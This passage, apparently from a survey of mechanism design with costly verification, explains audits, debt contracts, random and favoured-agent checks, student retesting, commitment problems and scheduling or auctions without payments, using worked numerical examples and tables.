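10 − 0.8*F* ≤ −0.1*F*, so *F* ≥ 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3.

Without false alarms, a fine of 12.5 would be enough. False alarms require a larger fine because honest agents are sometimes fined too, so only the extra 70 percentage points in a liar's chance of being fined deter lying. An honest agent now expects to lose about 1.4, and the participation constraint fails unless the designer compensates it. Paying everyone 1.43 covers this loss on average without changing the incentives. A designer who keeps the fines can use them to fund this payment, but a flagged honest agent still has a net loss of 12.9, so risk-averse agents would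 want a larger payment.

The table gives the smallest fine that deters lying when the designer checks only some agents, chosen at random. The last column covers a designer who cannot fine anyone and instead promises every agent a bonus, then withholds it from those it flags.

| Share of agents checked | Smallest fine | Honest agents who pay it | Average loss per honest agent | Average bonus per honest agent if fines are impossible |
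|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.29 | 1 in 10 | 1.43 | 12.86 |
| 10% | 142.86 | 1 in 100 | 1.43 | 141.43 |
| 1% | 1,428.57 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.43 | 1,427.14 |

If agents care only about their average payoffs and can pay any fine, Becker's advice still holds despite false alarms. Rarer checks save money, and the average loss to honest agents stays at 1.43. But fewer honest agents bear that loss, and each pays more, to the point where one in a thousand owes 1,429. A cap on fines limits how rare checks can be. With a cap of 20, the designer must check at least 71% of agents, and with a cap below 14.29, even checking everyone won't deter the lie.

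If the designer must guarantee that no honest agent ever loses money, the only possible penalty is withholding a reward. Every honest agent must then usually receive the reward, which has to be much larger when checks are rare. Reducing checks from 100% to 1% raises the average reward from 13 to 1,427.

A stricter standard of proof can help or hurt, depending on the cap on fines. Suppose the stricter standard flags 40% of liars and 1% of honest agents. The fine needed to deter lying rises to 25.6, but an honest agent's average loss drops to 0.26. If fines cannot exceed 20, only the looser standard deters the lie. A designer who relies on bonuses would also prefer the looser standard, because it costs 12.9 per honest agent rather than 25.4.

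Checks can also hurt honest agents. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies creditors who claim shares of an estate too small to cover them all. Each creditor pays legal costs for every unit it claims, and false units cost at least as much as true ones. Honest creditors claim too little if proving a true unit costs more than the unit brings in, and creditors inflate their claims if a false unit costs less than it brings in.

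Under proportional division, an extra unit of claim can add almost nothing to a creditor's share or almost its full value. With an estate of 100 and claims of 100 and 1, the larger creditor's last unit adds about 0.01. Proportional division therefore keeps every creditor honest only if proving true claims is free. For two creditors, Zumer and colleagues show that a Talmudic rule works better. It gives each creditor the part of the estate that the other does not claim, and splits the rest equally. Each extra unit of claim, up to the size of the estate, then adds half a unit, so creditors are honest if true units cost at most 0.5 to prove and false ones cost at least 0.5. No other piecewise smooth rule keeps creditors honest over a wider range of costs.

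When a check gives a noisy score rather than flagging a lie, the designer does not need to decide who lied. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, the examiner retests a student who claims a score of *x* with probability *x*. A retested student who scores *s* gets a grade of 2*s* − ¾, and everyone else gets *x* + ¼. For a student whose true average is *t*, the expected grade is ¼ + 2*xt* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = *t*. A student with an average of 0.6 expects a grade of 0.61 if they report honestly and 0.52 if they claim 0.9.

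An honest student can still be unlucky, since a retest score of 0 gives a grade of −¾, but on average they never get less than they deserve. If competence is spread evenly, the examiner retests half the students and gives grades that are 1/12 too high on average. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat's paper also extends the scheme so that retests and excess grades shrink towards zero, provided grades can be as negative as necessary. It conjectures that when grades can't be negative, noisy retests allow nothing better than a mixture of testing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

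## How should a mechanism use checks that cost money?

A lender, tax office or examiner pays for every check and chooses whom to check, instead of facing a fixed chance of catching each lie. It tries to use the fewest checks that still keep people honest. Except where noted, checks here always reveal the truth.

### Why a borrower pays a fixed sum

Economists call the basic problem *costly state verification*, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). A firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm sees what the project earns. An audit reveals the return to the lender but costs money. Before the project starts, the firm and the lender agree which returns lead to an audit and how much the firm pays in each case.

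Suppose each report either always leads to an audit or never does. The reports that never lead to an audit must all carry the same payment, *D*, because otherwise the firm would choose the cheapest of them. An audited firm must owe less than *D*, or it would pay *D* and avoid the audit.

If both sides care only about average earnings, these two conditions lead to ordinary debt with bankruptcy. The firm pays a fixed sum *D*, and if it reports too little to pay, the lender audits it and takes the whole return. The lender must audit every return below *D* because the firm cannot pay *D* out of it. Auditing higher returns is pointless, because a firm never pays more than *D* after an audit. The lender should take everything an audit uncovers because collecting more from failed projects lets it lower *D*, which means fewer audits.

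For example, suppose a project earns anything between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, an audit costs the lender 5, and the lender wants to recover, on average, the 35 it lent. A debt of 50 lets it break even. Half the time the lender collects 50, and the other half it collects 25 on average and spends 5 on the audit. If the lender took a percentage of the return instead, the payment would vary with every report, so the lender would have to audit every time. It would then need 80% of the return to break even, and audits would cost 5 instead of an average of 2.50.

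Townsend's proofs cover firms that dislike risk, and under his conditions the lender still audits only returns below a cutoff. He applies the same result to insurance, where the policyholder pays a premium and files a claim only when the loss exceeds a deductible, because smaller losses are not worth the cost of checking.

### Auditing at random

A lender can keep a firm honest without auditing every low report. Suppose the firm's project earns 100 or 20 with equal probability, and the firm owes 60 in the good case and 20 in the bad one. A firm that earned 100 keeps 40 if it reports honestly. If it reports 20, it keeps 80 if it isn't audited and nothing if it is. Auditing half of the low reports at random lowers the expected payoff from lying to 40, the same as from honesty, so the lender can skip the other half. Townsend used a case with two possible returns to prove that random audits can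 do better than guaranteed ones, and he called this a major criticism of his own fixed scheme.

In 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out the best random audits when a firm's return can take many values. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate and sharpen their results. The firm hands over everything it claims to have earned, and the lender audits it with a probability that falls as the amount handed over rises. The firm then gets a refund. If an audit exposes a lie, the lender keeps the whole return. An honest firm can receive a larger refund after an audit than without one.

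The table applies these rules to three possible returns, when the lender wants to collect 20, 40 and 50 on average.

| Return | Chance of audit | Firm pays if there is no audit | Honest firm pays after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 10% | 44.44 | 0 |
| 100 | 0% | 50 | (no audit) |

A firm that earned 100 and reports 60 is audited one time in ten and loses everything; otherwise it pays 44.44. Its average loss is 50, the same as if it had reported honestly. If firms reporting 60 paid 40 with or without an audit, a firm whose lie went undetected would pay less, so the lender would have to audit one such report in six. Returning money after an audit requires fewer audits because only honest firms receive it, while a lower payment without an audit also makes lying more attractive.

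If the three returns are equally likely, the lender audits 20% of firms. A plain debt of 45 would collect the same total but require auditing every firm that reports 20, a third of all firms. Kattwinkel and Preusser call a scheme efficient if no other scheme collects more, or audits less, at some return without doing worse at another. They show that when returns can take any value within a range, the efficient schemes without random audits are exactly the debt contracts.

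Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, reach similar conclusions for a government that taxes incomes it must pay to observe. Under very general conditions, the government should audit some tax returns at random and reward the taxpayers it finds to be honest.

### Choosing a winner without payments

Many designers cannot charge or pay agents. A government would not normally sell a new hospital to the highest-bidding town, and a dean does not auction a teaching post among departments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this case. Every agent wants the object, and each knows how much the designer would gain by giving it to that agent. The designer can pay to check a claim, but can punish a liar only by withholding the object.

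Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the designer does best with a *favoured-agent mechanism*, or a random choice among equally good ones. The designer picks one agent to favour and sets a threshold. If no other agent's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object without a check. Otherwise the designer checks the agent whose claim is highest after subtracting that cost, and gives that agent the object if the claim is true. If the designer always checked the agent with the best claim, it would pay for a check even when the choice hardly mattered.

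Suppose the hospital's value in town A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the same is true in town B. Checking A's claim costs 8 and checking B's costs 2. If the government favours A, giving A the hospital unchecked is worth 50 on average. The government could instead compare the towns after checking costs and check the winner. If B's claim minus its checking cost is 32, this option is worth 32 when A's value is below 40 and 62 on average when it is above, for an overall average of 50. The two options are therefore equal when B claims 34, which is 32 after the cost of checking. If B claims less than 34, A gets the hospital with no check. If B claims more, the government checks whichever town is ahead after costs.

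Neither town can gain by lying. When B claims less than 34, A wins whatever A claims, and in every other case the winner is checked.

| Rule | Average value after checking costs |
|---|---|
| Choose a town without checking | 50.0 |
| Always check the town that is ahead | 61.8 |
| Favour B, with the best threshold for B (18) | 62.2 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 32 | 63.5 |
| Know both values for free | 66.7 |

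The rule makes some poor choices, such as giving A the hospital when A's value is 1 and B's is 33. Favouring A is still worthwhile because A then needs fewer checks. A wins 34% of the time even if its value is 0, so the government needs to check A just often enough to cancel what a false claim would add to that chance. Town B would win nothing by admitting to a low value, so every award to B needs a check.

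The best agent to favour is the one with the highest threshold. Other things equal, an agent's threshold is higher if its claims cost more to check, its value is higher on average, or its value is less uncertain. An agent might therefore make its records harder to inspect in order to become the favourite. But the favoured agent may rarely win, and in one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples it gets the object only slightly more than 1% of the time.

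Honesty is each agent's best choice in this mechanism whatever the others report. When the designer has a fixed number of checks instead of paying for each one, Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, find that the best mechanism makes honesty optimal only on average, given what an agent expects its rivals to report. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how to divide a good among agents who all want as much as possible when the designer can audit only some of them. The best mechanism combines random audits of selected agents with shares that differ from the designer's ideal.

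### When the penalty is limited

An employer often learns how good an applicant was only after hiring them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that this discovery is free but comes too late to take back the whole prize. In their job example, the employer can fire the new employee or deny a promotion, but the employee has already gained something from the job.

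Suppose the penalty for a false claim destroys 60% of the job's value. An applicant who lies and wins still keeps 40%, so the weakest applicants, when honest, must win at least 40% as often as the strongest, or they would pretend to be the strongest. Always hiring the applicant with the highest claim would break this condition.

With many applicants, the best mechanism shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks from the list at random. If applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 60% penalty gives a threshold of about 61 and shortlists 40% of those below it. The average quality of the person hired is also 61, compared with 50 for a random choice, and adding more applicants cannot raise it. A 90% penalty would raise it to 76. With few applicants, the highest claim wins, but the employer restricts the range of claims at both ends. This raises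 the weakest applicants' chances and lowers the strongest applicants' chances enough that no one gains by lying.

*Mechanism design with costly verification and limited punishments* (Yunan Li, 2020) combines limited penalties with checks that cost money. If a check removes only 60% of a liar's gain, the designer must check 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as often as when it can withhold the whole prize. Even if the designer checks every winner, a liar keeps 40% of the gain, so the limit on the strongest applicants' advantage remains. The best mechanism treats all agents below a lower threshold alike and all agents above an upper threshold alike. The upper group disappears when there are few agents, and with many agents the mechanism becomes a shortlist again.

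### Retesting students who grade themselves

The home exam in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* has no scarce prize. If no grade can be negative, giving exact grades requires retesting everyone who claims more than 0.

The examiner can save on retests by being generous to weak students. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat's mechanism sets a cutoff *γ* and gives every student who claims *γ* or less a grade of *γ*, with no retest. A student who claims a higher score *x* faces a retest with probability

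(*x* − *γ*)/(*x* + *ξ*),

where −*ξ* is the lowest grade the examiner can give. Students who confirm their claim get *x*, and the others get −*ξ*. With these probabilities, a student who lies expects a grade of exactly *γ*, whatever the claim. Honest students get at least *γ*, so nobody gains by lying.

The table shows the cost of each cutoff when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Cutoff | Average excess in grades | Students retested if the lowest grade is 0 | Students retested if the lowest grade is −1 |
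|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

No other mechanism can do better on both measures if honesty must always be optimal and honest students must never get less than they deserve. If *γ* is the highest grade a liar can expect from such a mechanism, every honest student must expect at least *γ*, so the mechanism is at least as generous as the one with cutoff *γ*. It must also retest every claim at least as often as the formula requires. Otherwise a liar could expect more than *γ*, because a student whom the examiner does not retest gets at least the score they claimed.

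The savings are greater when few students deserve very low grades. If scores are distributed as they are on the SAT, the American college admission test, the examiner can keep the average excess below 5% of the grade by retesting 20% of students. The same method works for taxes if a grade of 1 stands for paying no tax and 0 for paying one's whole income. With American incomes and tax brackets from 2013, the government could collect exactly the right taxes by auditing 30% of people and taking the whole income of anyone who cheated. Capping the top rate at 25% would cut audits to 14.6% and lose 0.3% of income on average.

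The examiner can set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports, without knowing the distribution of scores in advance. No student then influences their own cutoff. With *n* students, this adds at most 1/*n* to the average excess and does not increase the number of retests.

Noisy retests are a bigger problem, because an honest student may have a bad day and be penalized. When scores are evenly spread, the scheme described earlier, which bases the grade on the retest score, has to retest half the students to reach an average excess of 1/12. With exact retests and the same lowest grade of −0.75, the cutoff mechanism reaches the same average excess by retesting only 11%. Meir and colleagues do not prove that their noisy schemes are the best possible, so some of this gap may be due to the schemes rather than the noise.

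The paper also shows that an examiner could avoid all retests if it knew exactly how many students deserved each score. If more students claim a score than deserve it, the examiner retests everyone who claimed the highest such score. In the only equilibrium, all students are honest and nobody takes a retest, even though retests are noisy. But honesty is a student's best choice here only if the others are honest too, and an examiner rarely has such exact information. The paper calls this a toy mechanism.

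### Checking over time

A designer who makes decisions over a long period can use future decisions as a reward. In Li and Libgober's *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (2026), a company's board wants to buy one other firm. Its chief executive finds a new target each period, sees whether it is good or bad, and wants any purchase to go through. The board cannot pay for honesty, but it can check a target for a fee. If it catches a lie, it never buys anything.

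Suppose one target in five is worth 100 to the board and the rest are worth 40, each period of delay reduces values by 10%, and a check costs 40. The best plan lasts at most seven periods. The board buys the first target that the chief executive calls good, unless a check exposes a lie, and in the seventh period it buys whatever target is available. It checks 31% of "good" reports in the first period, 10% in the sixth and none in the seventh.

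The checks become rarer as the deadline approaches because the chief executive has more to lose. A chief executive caught lying loses the purchase they would eventually get by being honest, and that purchase is worth more to them the sooner it will come. The plan is worth 62 to the board, compared with 52 for buying the first target unchecked and 71 if the board could see quality for free. If a check cost only 20, the board would wait up to 14 periods.

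Two conditions can delay or reverse this pattern. If a check costs more than a good target is worth, the board may start without checks and begin checking later. Until then, it approves a "good" report only with some probability and otherwise gives up on buying permanently. If the board has little time and bad targets are worse than buying nothing, checks can become more frequent towards the end.

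Tax audits can also become more likely with time. Ravikumar and Zhang (2012), in *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, study a taxpayer who starts with a low income and may move to a permanently high one without reporting it. The optimal audits come in cycles, in which the tax office does not audit at first and starts auditing at random once the taxpayer has reported low income for long enough.

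Public housing poses a different timing problem because people and homes both arrive unpredictably. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, model a designer who pays for each person waiting, each empty home and each check, and who wants to house the people with the greatest need. They rule out keeping a home empty while people are waiting.

The best mechanism admits a person to the queue only if their claimed need exceeds a threshold that depends on how many people are already waiting. When the queue is full, a new arrival with a strong enough claim replaces the person with the weakest claim. When a home becomes free, it goes to the person with the strongest claim. The designer checks that claim only then, because an earlier check might be wasted on someone who later loses their place. The threshold falls as empty homes accumulate. Thresholds are higher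 when checks cost more and lower when homes become available faster.

The result depends on applicants not seeing the queue and losing nothing by waiting. An applicant who had to sleep somewhere else while waiting might leave, or choose what to claim based on the queue's length.

### Who makes sure that the checks happen?

All these mechanisms assume the designer will carry out the checks it announced. But if the threat of checks works, everyone is honest and each check only confirms what the designer already believes. A lender who receives a report of 20 and knows that firms are honest would rather not pay for the audit. If firms expect this, they will lie. Pollrich (2017) adds in *Mediated audits* that random audits are hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the designer is following the announced probabilities.

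Without a binding commitment, a designer checks only if enough agents lie to make checking worthwhile. In the example with returns of 100 and 20, suppose an audit costs 5 and the lender keeps the extra 80 that it seizes from a liar. The lender will audit reports of 20 only if at least one in 16 is false, so one in 15 successful firms must be lying. If the lender recovered only the missing 40, one in seven would have to lie. If it recovered nothing, it would never audit and every successful firm would lie.

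The loss from weak commitment depends on what the designer gains by catching a liar. Lenders and tax offices gain money, but an examiner gains nothing from giving a student a negative grade. Di Porto and co-authors use Italian audit data to estimate the loss when enforcement does not follow a committed policy.

One remedy is to delegate the checks to someone with different incentives, as Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee proposed for income tax audits in 1989. Pollrich considers a mediator who receives the agent's report and tells the designer whether to audit.

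The designer could also pay for a fixed number of audits in advance, so that skipping one saves nothing. But a fixed number of audits gives weaker protection when many people lie. Suppose 30 firms have borrowed, half of them earned only 20, and the lender has paid for ten audits. If all the firms are honest, a report of 20 leads to an audit two times in three, which is enough to deter lying. If all the successful firms lie, the chance falls to one in three, and lying is profitable. Either situation can persist. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies both a designer with a fixed audit budget and one who pays for each audit. In its model, the designer can commit in advance to audit rates that depend on the whole set of reports.

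Committing to checks in advance has a drawback when the designer may learn something useful later. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models an investor representative who can re-examine a company auditor's clean reports. It compares a representative who fixes the amount of re-examination before the auditor starts work with one who decides afterwards using private information. The fixed plan can influence how hard the auditor works, but it cannot respond to warning signs. Real inspectors can usually commit to some extent and still respond to what they learn.

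Li and Libgober's board must commit to refusing all later purchases after it catches a lie, even if an excellent target turns up, and to buying at the deadline even if the target is bad. When Li and Libgober weaken the board's power to commit, the probabilities of checking change, but checks still become rarer as honest reports of bad targets accumulate.

The designer can avoid the commitment problem by making people prove their claims at their own expense, as in the bankruptcy model of Zumer and colleagues. Nobody then has to carry out a threat, but honest creditors pay too. If proving a true claim costs 0.2 per unit and two honest creditors claim 100 and 60 from an estate of 100, they spend 32 on proof. The division rules that allow honesty over the widest range of legal costs also keep this loss the smallest among all rules that allow honesty.

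## Can monitoring take the place of payments?

A designer who assigns work can't deter lies by withholding a prize, as a designer who gives away a hospital can, and some of these designers can't pay either. An operating system, for example, doesn't pay programmers to run their programs. If machine owners must do their assigned work without pay, each would rather see it go to someone else. Only monitoring for over-reported running times can then make an owner admit to having a fast machine.

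### Why unmonitored owners never admit to being fast

Suppose the designer has one task and can neither pay the owners nor monitor them. An owner's expected cost is its true time multiplied by its chance of getting the task. If that chance depended on the owner's own report, the owner would give whichever report made the chance smallest. A truthful mechanism must therefore set each owner's chance from the other owners' reports alone.

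Suppose every machine reports 1,000 hours. If machine 1 had reported 1 hour instead, a designer who wants an expected time within 100 times the best would have to give it the task with a probability of at least 90%. Machine 1's chance does not depend on its own report, so it is also at least 90% when it reports 1,000 hours. The same is true of every other machine, so the chances add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Longer times rule out every other such guarantee in the same way.

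### A lottery among machines

In *Scheduling without payments*, Koutsoupias assumes that owners are monitored for over-reporting, so an owner who gets the task must spend the larger of its true and declared times on it. A mechanism is then truthful exactly when declaring a higher time never raises the owner's chance of getting the task and never lowers its expected hours, which are the declared time multiplied by that chance. Owners gain nothing by understating their times, since that can't reduce their chance of getting the task, or by overstating them, since that can't reduce their expected hours.

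The designer has to randomise who gets the task, because an owner who was certain to get it by declaring 4 hours and certain to avoid it by declaring 7 would declare 7 and do nothing.

Koutsoupias writes the probabilities as integrals, but they are equivalent to a simple lottery. The designer draws a random number for each machine between 0 and its declared time, then gives the task to the machine with the lowest number. If two machines declare *t*₁ and a longer time *t*₂, the slower one gets the task with probability *t*₁/(2*t*₂). If the true times are 4 and 6 hours, the 4-hour machine gets it with probability 2/3.

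The table shows what each owner can expect when the other is honest.

| Declared time | 4-hour machine: chance of the task | Its expected hours | 6-hour machine: chance of the task | Its expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 3.00 | 62.5% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 66.7% | **2.67** | 50% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 58.3% | 2.92 | 40% | 2.40 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.00 | 33.3% | **2.00** |
| 12 | 25% | 3.00 | 16.7% | 2.00 |

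The owner of the 4-hour machine does worse by telling any lie. The owner of the 6-hour machine does as well by exaggerating as by telling the truth, because its chance of getting the job is inversely proportional to the time it declares.

With more machines, an honest or exaggerating owner's expected hours are

∫₀^*m* ∏ (1 − *x*/*t*ⱼ) d*x*,

where *m* is the lowest time that anyone declares and the product runs over the owner's rivals. Each factor is the chance that a rival's number is above *x*. The owner's own declaration matters only if it is the lowest, and in that case raising it raises *m* and with it the expected hours.

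With *n* machines, the formula also keeps the expected time to at most (*n* + 1)/2 times the best possible, even if the slower owners exaggerate. For every machine except the fastest, the product includes the factor 1 − *x*/*m*, which limits that machine's expected hours to *m*/2. For the machines that need 4, 6 and 9 hours, the chances are 54%, 28% and 17%, and the task takes 5.43 hours on average instead of 4. A simpler mechanism, in which each machine's chance is inversely proportional to its declared time, is also truthful. With it, the task would take 5.68 hours on average, and the worst-case ratio to the best possible time is *n*.

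Koutsoupias proves that no truthful mechanism without payments can beat (*n* + 1)/2. Suppose two machines need 1 hour for a task and the rest need an enormous amount of time. A designer who treats machines alike must give the task to each fast machine with probability about 1/2, so each has an expected workload of about half an hour. If one of the two were actually slow, its expected workload would also have to be at least half an hour, or the owner of a fast machine would claim it was slow. So when only one machine is fast, each of the other *n* − 1 must have an expected workload of at least half an hour, and the fast one has nearly a full hour.

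### Many tasks

Running a separate lottery for each task keeps the total hours within (*n* + 1)/2 times the minimum, but it only guarantees a makespan within *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times the minimum. *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou, 2016) shows that the makespan can be about that bad when there are many machines. In its example, there are *n* machines and *n* tasks, and each machine can do a different task in 1 hour but needs *n*³ hours for any other. A given task goes to a slow machine with probability of about 1/(2*n*²), but there are *n* tasks, and a task on a slow machine takes *n*³ hours. The expected makespan is therefore about *n*²/2 hours, while the minimum is 1 hour.

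Their own mechanism considers all the tasks together. The designer finds the shortest time *T* in which the machines could finish if tasks could be split between them. In the best split, every machine works for exactly *T* hours, because otherwise a busier machine could pass some work to a less busy one. Each owner's cost is therefore *T*, the quantity the designer is minimising. Exaggerating can only raise *T*. Understating produces a split in which the owner works at least as long as it would after an honest report.

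If tasks can be split, this mechanism reaches the optimum. If they cannot, the designer uses each machine's share of a task as its probability of getting the whole task, and the approximation ratio is at most *n*.

The table compares the best worst-case ratios for truthful mechanisms with ten machines. Li and Anastasiadis and colleagues established both 5.5 figures for payments.

| What the designer can use | One task | Many tasks | Many tasks that can be split |
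|---|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Monitoring of over-reports only | 5.5 | between 5.5 and 10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Monitoring works better than payments for tasks that can be split, but payments work better for a single task. When a task is split, every machine does some work, so monitoring always penalizes an owner who exaggerates. With a single task, an owner who exaggerates enough usually does no work and so avoids the penalty.

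### Letting owners exaggerate

Truthful mechanisms are not always the best choice here, because the revelation principle fails. Giannakopoulos and colleagues give a rule for allocating one task that is nearly optimal even though some owners exaggerate their machines' times. In a two-machine version, if the declared times differ by at least 1%, the machine with the higher declared time gets the task with probability (lower time)/(100 × higher time), and otherwise the other machine gets it. If the times are closer than that but not equal, the machine with the higher time gets the task with probability 99%, which discourages near-ties.

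If the true times are 4 and 6 hours, declaring 4 and 404 hours is an equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by changing only its own report. The slower machine gets the task about once in 10,000 times, and the expected time is 4.04 hours. In every equilibrium without random reports, the expected time is within 1% of the best time.

A truthful mechanism cannot copy this by treating a report of 6 as a report of 404. The owner of the 4-hour machine could then report 6 and get the same tiny chance of the task, while risking only 6 hours of work instead of 404.

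The rule's good result depends on the owners settling into the equilibrium, whereas in the lottery honesty is a best choice whatever the rivals do. The owner of the 6-hour machine gains nothing by declaring 404 rather than 6, but if it declares 6, the other owner does better by claiming 7 and almost certainly avoiding the task. If the designer applies the rule to many tasks separately, the ratio for the makespan rises to about *n*. No other rule that treats machines alike and tasks separately can get below about *n*/2.

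### Sharing out a computer's memory

In the memory-allocation problem of Kovács and colleagues, the agents are programmers who want memory from the designer, an operating system. Each programmer knows how their program's running time falls as it gets more memory, and could claim to need a lot. The operating system's goal is for the last program to finish as early as possible.

They first allow strong monitoring, including the cut-off for programs that run past their declared time, but no transfers of any kind.

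Suppose the computer has 10 gigabytes. Program A takes 2 hours with at least 6 gigabytes and 8 hours with less, and program B takes 3 hours with at least 6 gigabytes and 5 hours with less. The system knows these running times, but only the programmers know that the thresholds are 6. The best choice is to give A 6 gigabytes and let B run slowly, for a makespan of 5 hours. If B's programmer claims that 4 gigabytes are enough, B gets 4 and the system cuts it off after 3 hours, before it finishes. If the programmer claims that B needs 8, B still runs slowly because 8 gigabytes are even harder to fit alongside A's 6.

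The general argument is similar. A programmer gains by overstating a threshold only if the larger demand succeeds where the honest one fails, and this never happens under an optimal schedule with a fixed tie-breaking rule. A truthful mechanism can therefore achieve the best makespan, even if running times fall in several known steps.

The result no longer holds if the running times are private too. B's programmer can claim that B would take 50 hours without enough memory, when it would really take 5. The system then gives the memory to B, which finishes in 3 hours, while A takes 8. Nobody discovers the lie, because B never runs with little memory.

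Kovács and colleagues show that no truthful rule without transfers can then guarantee any ratio. Suppose a rule guarantees a makespan less than 10 times the best possible. Two programs each take 1 hour with enough memory, but there is only enough for one of them. Without it, A takes 11 hours and B takes 1.1, so the rule must give the memory to A. Now suppose B would really take 110 hours without it. If the rule then gave the memory to B, a programmer whose program takes 1.1 hours would claim 110 and finish in 1 hour instead of 1.1. The rule must therefore still give the memory to A, and the makespan is 110 hours when it could have been 11. The same construction rules out any other ratio.

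### Waiting as a payment

The operating system cannot charge programmers money, but it can make them wait before their programs start. A programmer minds an hour of waiting as much as an hour of running. Nobody receives what the programmer loses, so economists call such penalties *money burning*.

Kovács and colleagues retain the monitoring of over-reports, drop the cut-off for programs that run over, and add waiting times. They first consider memory divided into fixed-size chunks, one for each program. The system gives the smallest chunk to the program that would run fastest with it, the next smallest to the remaining program that would run fastest with that chunk, and so on. This minimises the makespan. Each program then waits just long enough for its total time to match the longest run among programs with smaller chunks.

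| Program | Hours with 1, 2 or 4 gigabytes | Chunk | Running time | Wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 5, 4 | 1 GB | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Q | 9, 4, 2 | 2 GB | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 12, 10, 8 | 4 GB | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Without the waits, P's programmer could claim to need 20 hours with 1 gigabyte. Q would then get the smallest chunk, and P would get 2 gigabytes and finish in 5 hours instead of 6. With the waits, no program with a larger chunk can finish before Q, which takes 9 hours, so P would finish after 9 hours, 3 hours later than if its programmer had told the truth.

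The waits do not lengthen the makespan because no program waits beyond the longest running time. They are also the shortest waits that keep this allocation truthful. But without them Q could have finished 2 hours earlier, which a designer who cares about the average finishing time would count as a loss. Kovács and colleagues leave the sum of the programs' total times as an open problem.

The scheme fails if the system also chooses the chunk sizes. Suppose there are 6 units of memory. One program always takes 1 hour, another takes 5 hours with 1 unit and 3 with more, and a third takes 7 hours with fewer than 4 units and 3 with at least 4. The best division is 1, 1 and 4 units, which gives a makespan of 5 hours. If the second programmer claims that their program takes 8 hours with 1 unit, an even division becomes optimal. The second program then runs in 3 hours without waiting, and the makespan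 rises to 7 hours.

The remedy is to make some programs wait longer. The system finds the shortest makespan *M* and gives each program the least memory it needs to finish by *M*. Every program that needs more than 1 unit waits until its total time is *M*. The second programmer's lie now leads to a total time of 7 hours rather than 5. No program does worse than it would with a single unit, because a program that needs more than 1 unit to finish by *M* would take longer than *M* with only 1.

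### Auctions without money

Without payments or checks, bidders in an auction would greatly exaggerate how much they value what is for sale. A designer facing *n* bidders then cannot guarantee more than 1/*n* of the best total value, even with a single good.

*Combinatorial Auctions without Money* (Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, 2013) studies auctions in which bidders want bundles of goods and the designer can check the winners. In the main example, a government hands out licences to sell a product in various cities at a price it sets. A company's profit from a set of cities depends on how much stock it already holds there. An inspector can count the stock, and a company can hide stock but can't invent it, so a winner cannot overstate its value for the bundle it receives. Overstating a value corresponds to understating a cost, so this is verification of under-reports.

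The model imposes a ruinous penalty on a bidder caught lying, such as exclusion from future auctions. But taking back the bundle would be enough to ensure truthfulness, because an honest bidder's utility is never negative.

If each bidder wants only one particular bundle, verification replaces money completely. In a truthful auction with money, rival bids set a threshold that a bidder must beat, and a winner pays that threshold. With verification, the designer can keep the same allocation rule and charge nothing. If two bidders value a good at 10 and 7, the first gets it for free instead of paying 7. The second would have to claim more than 10 to win, and the inspector would find that the good is worth only 7 to it.

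The equivalence fails when bidders would accept any of several bundles. Suppose two bidders each want one of two goods, A and B, and value A at 11 and B at 10. A designer who guarantees more than about half the best total must give out both goods, so one bidder gets B. That bidder might claim that B is worthless to it to get A. Verification cannot catch this lie because it understates a value. A truthful mechanism therefore cannot give the bidder A even when B is worthless to it, and achieves a total value of 11 instead of 21. Fotakis and colleagues use this argument to prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism with verification and no money can have an approximation ratio below 2. VCG payments would reach the best total by charging more for A.

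Verification can also support rules that no payments can. Consider the greedy rule, which accepts the highest bids first and skips any that conflict with those already accepted. Suppose a rival bids 10 for good A. A bidder who values A at 11 and B at 10 gets A, and a bidder who values A at 9 and B at 1 gets B. To stop the second bidder from copying the first, A would have to cost at least 8 more than B. But the first bidder would then prefer B, since A is worth only 1 more to it. With verification, no prices are needed, because the second bidder cannot claim that A is worth 11 to it.

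The greedy rule's ratio is at most the smaller of *d* + 1 and the total number of goods, where *d* is the number of goods in the largest bundle anyone wants. For bundles of at most two goods, the ratio is therefore at most 3, while the ratio of truthful greedy mechanisms with money grows with the number of goods. *The Power of Verification for Greedy Mechanism Design*, a later paper by Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre, distinguishes checks on the winning bundle alone from stronger checks that also cover its subsets.

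### When observation can replace money

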